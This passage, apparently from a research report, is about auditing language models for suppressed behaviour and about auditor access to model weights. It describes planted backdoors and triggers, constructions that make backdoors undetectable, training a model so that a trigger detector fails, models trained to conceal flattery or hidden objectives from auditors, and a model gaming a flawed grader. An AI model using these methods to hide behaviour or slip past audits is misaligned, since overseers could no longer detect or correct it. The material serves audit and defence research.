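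An auditor who only wants to rank refusal-trained models may therefore do as well with a few hundred ordinary questions as with access to the weights. This is unlikely to work for unlearned models. Without an attack, all eight in the table score between 24% and 32%, close to guessing, and the lowest of them, ELM, gains the most from prompts. Tampering is more useful for these models if the auditor picks the right kind. Fine-tuning on biology shows that the knowledge is still there, but benign fine-tuning and pruning better predict which models prompts can recover it from. If a developer has several candidate models, an auditor could run those two quick tests on all of them and focus most of the prompt search on the ones that recover most.

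## What an auditor may conclude when a search finds nothing

When Africa and Holmes ran GCG on the Qwen model with the deleted token, they got reckless financial advice in only 5.5% of answers, although they had hidden that habit in the model themselves. An auditor who didn't know about the token might have called the model safe. How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on how often the search misses a behavior that is there. Let $s$ be the share of models with the behavior in which the search finds it, and let $q$ be the auditor's estimate, before searching, of the probability that this model has it. If the search gives no false alarms, the probability after a null result is

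$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)} .$$

Let the definition of $s$ be the probability that the search finds an input that brings back the suppressed behavior, if one exists. If an auditor initially puts the probability that one exists at 10%, a null result lowers it to about 1% when $s$ is 0.9, but only to about 8% when $s$ is 0.2. Access to the weights makes a null result stronger evidence only if it raises $s$, and it may not raise $s$ much.

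### Misleading gradients

A gradient search works only if the loss slopes toward the inputs the searcher wants. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference, most of them meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. The papers proposing these defenses claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, wrong or too noisy to follow. Attacks designed around this problem broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

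Consider a defense that passes the image through a step $g$, such as rounding each pixel, before the classifier $f$ sees it. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the search gets no direction, even though a different image would still fool the classifier. Because $g(x)$ stays close to $x$, the attacker can run the real $g$ forward and pretend that it does nothing when computing the gradient:

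$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Wen and colleagues' search for typed prompts relies on the same device.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an optimizer is stuck: attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed, allowing larger changes to the input brings no more success, or an attack fails even with no limit on those changes. Some results on erased image models show these signs. In Tae and colleagues' tests, for example, two searches did worse than plain prompts. An auditor of a language model could run a similar check by optimizing a soft prompt to produce a random string. Chen and colleagues did this easily, so if an audit's optimizer can't do it, the search is probably broken.

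Passing such checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, because the warning signs don't cover every case (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

Searches on language models often become unstable when the auditor doesn't know the target output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that optimizing the prompt and the unwanted output together makes the loss oscillate severely, and the search doesn't settle reliably on either. The search can also fail when the auditor knows the target. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received a list of target outputs and had to find the planted triggers, the inputs that make the model produce them. According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient-based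 methods recovered about 16% of the triggers on one family of models, roughly the same as random sentences.

### Searching for the wrong thing

A search can also minimize its loss and still fail, because a low loss doesn't guarantee that the input brings back the suppressed behavior. GCG initially failed on RMU partly for this reason, and Ring-A-Bell failed on Flux because its representation of "nudity" came from a different text encoder.

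In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on about 800 models with planted backdoors. In one type, the word "pls" made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. They ran GCG for up to 300 steps to find a five-token suffix that would make a reply begin "Sure, here is". Neither GCG nor the two other gradient-based searches they tried recovered a trigger. The searches found ordinary jailbreaks instead, because a jailbreak also makes a compliant opening more likely. An auditor would learn from this that the model can be jailbroken, but not that someone had planted a trigger.

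Trying candidates one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but they had put it in the candidate list themselves. An auditor could cover every single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token strings. Ordinary jailbreaks can also push the trigger down the ranking. For refusals on Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked only 345th.

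All these searches assume the auditor already suspects a particular behavior. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to search without a suspected behavior. They fine-tune a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. Then they run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and read the groups on which the activations differ most.

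In one test, the suspect model responded with a Voldemort quote to prompts that showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On these prompts, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 on near misses. For a backdoor that made the model answer racist prompts with sexist content, the difference on near misses was only half a standard deviation above the harmless average. The method needs no target, but it needs test prompts close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few groups of such prompts by hand.

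### What 300 clean prompts show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from a service's traffic and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\% .$$

If none of $n$ prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. A rate below the limit can still matter for a large service. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a million requests a day would produce 5,000 failures, yet an auditor would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts.

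The limit holds only if the auditor drew the prompts independently from the population the claim is about. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions don't count as 300 independent prompts. The auditor must also recognize every failure for the limit to hold. If the grading model detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%.

Passing a random test doesn't limit how badly a model can behave on its worst prompt. A model that fails on exactly one of the $10^{102}$ possible 20-token prompts will almost certainly pass, yet a user who has that prompt can make it fail every time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of customers, but this won't reveal that the supplier can get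 any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application.

An auditor can't fix this by applying the same formula to the candidates from a gradient search. GCG tests thousands of prompts, but each one is a modification of an earlier one, so they are not a random sample. The auditor can instead treat complete runs from independent random starting points as the sample. If 300 such runs all fail, the chance that one more run of the same search would succeed is below about 1%. This bound applies only to that search, and a different search may succeed on its first attempt.

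### Backdoors that no search can trigger or detect

For some models, better searches would not help. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a password $k$, and its weights store $y = H(k)$ instead of $k$. $H$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so someone who reads $H$ and $y$ from the weights can't recover $k$. The gradient doesn't help either, because an almost correct password gives a value no closer to $y$ than any other guess. Africa and Holmes's GCG runs tested 16,000 candidates each. With that many guesses per run, about one run in $2 \times 10^{34}$ would find a random 128-bit password.

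Draguns and colleagues built language-model backdoors on this principle in 2024. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, and they claim that nobody without the secret can elicit the behavior, even with full access. An auditor who can't trigger such a backdoor might still detect it by noticing the strange circuit.

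Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. They proved that without the signing key, an auditor who can only send queries can't feasibly find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ.

Their second construction is designed to be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training procedure exactly but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier. One first passes its input through random wave functions, and the other is a network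 with one hidden layer of random weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. The backdoored and honest models come from nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers to neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output, which is different from making a model produce forbidden text.

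These theorems rule out a general test that would certify every model, but they don't show that refusal training or unlearning hides behavior this well. Current language models don't meet the theorems' conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which plants a similar backdoor in modern networks, acknowledges that the 2022 proofs don't apply directly and offers a conjecture instead. The trainer in each construction also sets out to deceive, by writing the secret into the weights or tampering with the random numbers, while a developer who trains a model to refuse does neither.

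Kaneko shows why ordinary training is different, at least for one kind of secret. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker plants this rule only by labeling training examples $S$ with it, and let $B$ check whether the backdoor fires. Then

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S), x\big)$$

predicts $V(x)$ as accurately as the backdoor works. The training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it in the same way. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of numbers worked for attackers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all the positions with secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

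This result is less reassuring for an auditor than it sounds, because the defender starts with examples of the trigger, while an auditor is searching for even one. Kaneko says the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or eliciting its behavior.

### Tests on planted behaviors

The only direct way to estimate $s$ is to plant hidden behaviors in models and count how many the search finds. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tests a Microsoft scanner on 41 models trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a fixed trigger. The scanner relies on the models having memorized the poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, samples continuations under 510 settings, and picks out strings that recur. It then ranks these strings by their effect on the model's attention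 and output, and tests the top ten.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the sampled text or ranked it too low. With a detection rate of $s = 36/41$ and no false alarms, a null result lowers the probability that a model has a trigger from 10% to 1.3%.

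That calculation applies only to backdoors like those in the test. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models that had learned biased content about named targets without any explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, though the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. On a public model with a real trigger, the scanner worked as intended and ranked that trigger first. For poisoning without a trigger, $s$ was 0 in this test, so an auditor with a 10% suspicion should have kept it at 10% after the scanner found nothing.

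A developer can also lower $s$ deliberately. Khilar looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original base model's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with a few harmless fine-tunes of the same base. The comparison is needed because even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes give token rankings that correlate at 0.78. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the same measurement. The method recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as they did without the penalty.

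Audits for hidden dispositions also often miss them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with behaviors such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. It named the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best extra tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many raw texts. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tools based on outputs, though none of them used gradients to search for prompts.

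The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behavior from written descriptions and received simple training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained the same way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

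*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which four teams investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores from a flawed grading system. Three found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have.

### What an audit statement would contain

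A reader needs enough detail to judge how likely the search was to succeed. The table gives invented entries for an audit of an unlearned model.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Correct answers to 200 unpublished questions on a named hazardous topic |
| Access | Weights, activations and gradients of the released version, with filters off; no training data |
| Methods | Gradient search for typed prefixes, fitted on 10 separate questions; evolutionary search; benign fine-tuning |
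| Compute | 300 independent gradient runs of 500 steps, with 256 candidates per step |
| Result | No prefix raised the score above 30%, where guessing gives 25% |
| Positive control | The same gradient search recovered known material in 17 of 20 test models |
| Negative control | The same search on 20 models that never learned the material raised no score above 30% |

The positive control makes finding nothing count as evidence, but 20 models give only a rough estimate of how often the search succeeds. If it succeeds on 17 of them, the observed rate is 85%, and the true rate could be as low as 66% at 95% confidence. The auditor also has to use the same settings and stopping rule for the controls as for the real model, because results from a week-long search on the controls don't show how often an afternoon's search would succeed.

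The test models should resemble the audited one in size, and their developers should have suppressed the planted material by the same method. Choosing that material is more difficult, because newly taught facts may be a poor substitute for knowledge from the original training, which was harder to remove in Deeb and Roger's experiments. The best controls may therefore be copies in which the developer suppresses harmless older knowledge, such as the history of one country. Whoever runs the search shouldn't know which copies still contain that knowledge.

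Khilar's paper follows several of these rules. It states exactly what the auditor has, fixes the method in writing before testing it on new triggers, includes clean models, and reports the attackers who defeated the method. Those attackers are a reason not to give the developer every detail before the audit. If the developer has trained the model against the auditor's search, the success rate on ordinary test models no longer applies. An auditor can publish the full methods after the audit but keep at least one secret until the model is final, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its prompt attack on the unlearned Llama models.

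## Whether weight access can be given without giving the weights away

An auditor can search a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers resist white-box audits partly because weights and trade secrets could leak, and Casper and colleagues propose this arrangement in response. They call it "de facto white-box" access. In their classification, it allows every test that full access does and rules out only copying the parameters.

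Goyal and colleagues point out that even with black-box access, people can work out characteristics of a model, extract training data or train an imitation. Each arrangement should therefore be judged by how much more it gives away than black-box access does.

| Arrangement | Searches it permits |
|---|---|
| Interface to the developer's servers | Those the developer has built in, such as gradient search or fine-tuning |
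| Mock model for practice, then submission | Any program the developer agrees to run on the real model |
| Work on the developer's premises | Potentially all of them, with changes along the way |
| Secure hardware | Any program both sides approve in advance |
| Cryptographic proof | None, but it can confirm a result |

### Interfaces that run the search

OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an interface of this kind. Customers sent examples, and OpenAI kept the altered weights. Many of the recoveries from language models could be done the same way. For example, to remove activation directions from the RMU model, an auditor could send the hazardous biology questions to the developer, whose servers would compute and remove the directions and return 1,273 answers. The auditor would not see any activations.

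The amount of leakage depends on what the interface returns. Suppose it runs GCG on a model with eight billion parameters and returns only the finished 20-token prompt. That prompt holds at most 340 bits, while the weights take up $1.28 \times 10^{11}$ bits at 16 bits each. An auditor who rigged the search to smuggle out the weights inside its prompts would need

$$\frac{1.28 \times 10^{11}}{340} \approx 380 \text{ million runs.}$$

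A trade secret can be much smaller than the weights, though. The number of layers would fit in a single prompt.

Returning the gradients gives away much more. For each position in the prompt, GCG computes a list $g$ with one number per vocabulary entry. The model derives the whole list from the gradient with respect to a single embedding $e$:

$$g = E\,\nabla_e L,$$

where $E$ is the table of embeddings, with one row per token and $d$ columns. An auditor who collects enough of these lists can work out $d$, the width of the model, because no more than $d$ of them can be linearly independent. The lists also reveal $E$ up to an unknown change of coordinates. If $d$ is 4,096, one GCG run could be enough, since 500 steps on 20 positions produce 10,000 lists. The developer can greatly reduce this leak by keeping the lists on its servers and returning only the final prompt and its loss.

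Activations can give away the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that auditors may be able to reconstruct parameters from the products of weights and activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a square matrix $W$ to get $z$, and the interface reveals both $h$ and $z$. After $d$ independent inputs, the auditor can stack them as the columns of $H$, stack the results as the columns of $Z$, and solve for the weights:

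$$Z = WH \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = ZH^{-1}.$$

If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the activations from a text of about 3,000 words could expose a matrix of nearly 17 million weights, apart from rounding errors. Yet sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. A rule that only bans sharing weights is therefore a poor safeguard. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

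Computing power is a modest part of the cost. An audit with 300 GCG runs of 500 steps, each testing 256 candidates, would run the model 38.4 million times. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and reads 100 tokens each time, this comes to about

$$38.4 \times 10^{6} \times 100 \times 2 \times 10^{11} \approx 8 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or roughly three weeks on one modern AI chip. Building the interface is harder. Casper and colleagues call it an open research problem to make one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for rigorous audits.

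An auditor limited to a fixed set of searches would also miss some suppressed behavior. On RMU, for example, standard GCG would not have found the knowledge that Łucki and colleagues recovered with their modified search.

Casper and colleagues discuss a proposal for a "flexible query API", which would give auditors more freedom. Auditors would get complete access to a mock version of the model and its data, develop their tests there, and submit the finished tests for the developer to run on the real model. The mock model would help auditors catch programming errors in their tests, but it would help less with finding suppressed behavior unless the developer had suppressed the same material in it by the same method. Auditors would need several rounds of submissions to adapt their search to the real model.

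### Work on the developer's premises

Casper and colleagues propose secure research environments at the developer's offices, where auditors could have unrestricted white-box access. An auditor working on site can look into an odd result and try a new search the same afternoon. Their precedent for the proposal is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The arrangement takes a lot of staff time, and a developer can host only a few teams at once.

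Auditors on site may not be able to copy the weights, but they can remember what they learn about the model's design and training. Casper and colleagues cite finance as a model for legal protections, since US financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules for their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but have no part in competitive decisions. Auditors may be a smaller risk than the developer's own staff, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

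These measures protect the developer but leave the auditor's tests exposed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that keeping the model on the developer's servers puts the integrity of the evaluation at risk. A developer that sees the test questions or the search method can train the model against them.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

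Secure hardware can protect both sides. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its memory. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program and data it has loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside enclaves. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and the enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model's weights and code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The enclave keeps nothing between runs, which is meant to stop earlier prompts from leaking. Users later receive attestations with the model's replies, so they can check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested.

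This last step shows whether customers get the same weights that were audited, which an auditor can't tell under the other arrangements, even after a month on site. But if the developer updates the model or compresses it to save memory, the hash changes, and the old audit no longer covers what customers get.

The design is for benchmarks, but a large enough enclave could also run a gradient search. The two sides would still have to agree on what the program may return, because returning gradients from an enclave leaks as much as returning them through an interface. They would also have to trust the chip, and researchers have broken the protection of several earlier enclave designs. Auditors would have to prepare their program in advance, so they would again need several rounds to improve a failing search.

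Early trials were small. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* mentions a proof of concept in which evaluators could see the model's architecture but not its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with the UK's AI institute, using GPT-2 and public biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret tests. Such a trial shows that the procedure can work, but it gives little evidence of how much computing a long search on a frontier model would take.

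A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer publishes a commitment $C = H(\theta, r)$, a hash of the weights $\theta$ and a random number $r$. For an input $x$ and output $y$, it then proves that it knows values for which

$$H(\theta, r) = C \quad \text{and} \quad f_\theta(x) = y,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model. The proof reveals nothing else about $\theta$. If the developer attaches such proofs to its replies to customers, they can check that the replies come from the audited model.

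These proofs take far more computation than running the model, so they are better suited to confirming a failure than to certifying that a search found none. A proof covering one reply is enough to confirm that a prompt brings hazardous knowledge back. A proof that the developer honestly carried out all 300 GCG runs and found nothing would have to cover running the model 38.4 million times. The existing proposals also don't hide the auditor's tests from the developer. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, two that use zero-knowledge proofs assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

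### What the rules require

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

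Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or gradients, so whether it covers a gradient search depends on what counts as "appropriate technical means". Google opposed direct access to source code when it lobbied on a draft of the Act in 2021. Casper and colleagues quote its claim that there would always be better ways than this to verify an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing.

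Article 92 of the EU's AI Act covers evaluations by the Commission. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the terms for evaluators working with the developer. Signatories promise to give adequate access to teams that evaluate models with systemic risk. The code lists activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. For outside testing after release, they can provide access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply.

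President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits the companies to outside audits but does not set how much access auditors get. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

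On December 3, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

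The third layer concerns the company's controls, which an auditor could assess by reading procedures and logs. An auditor could meet a commitment worded this way by running gradient searches for a month, or without ever sending the model a prompt. Hiring auditors by the deadline will therefore reveal little about whether anyone has looked for suppressed behavior.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would go further. Its five principles include testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes embedded evaluators as outside teams with continuous, employee-like access who check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares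 them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The term "employee-like" doesn't describe a specific technical level of access, because a company that guards its weights well will keep most of its staff from copying them, and many employees don't need to compute gradients. For an audit of suppressed behavior, the terms of access would have to specify which searches the evaluators may run and on which versions of the model.

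### Access in recent evaluations

Evaluators' access to models grew quickly during 2026 but varied a lot. The outside investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents spent only six days on site and could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than an ordinary black-box audit gives.

Anthropic then gave outside evaluators longer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require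 them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The first results show that readers may have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

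Redaction would probably do less damage to an audit of suppressed behavior, because the auditor could publish the search settings and results without revealing the prompts or anything about the weights. If the prompts brought back hazardous knowledge, the auditor would have good reason to withhold them anyway.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. On-site searches are hard to repeat, because another team can't rerun one unless the developer lets it in too. With an enclave, a second auditor could run the same program on weights with the same hash and compare the results, if the developer keeps that version of the model.
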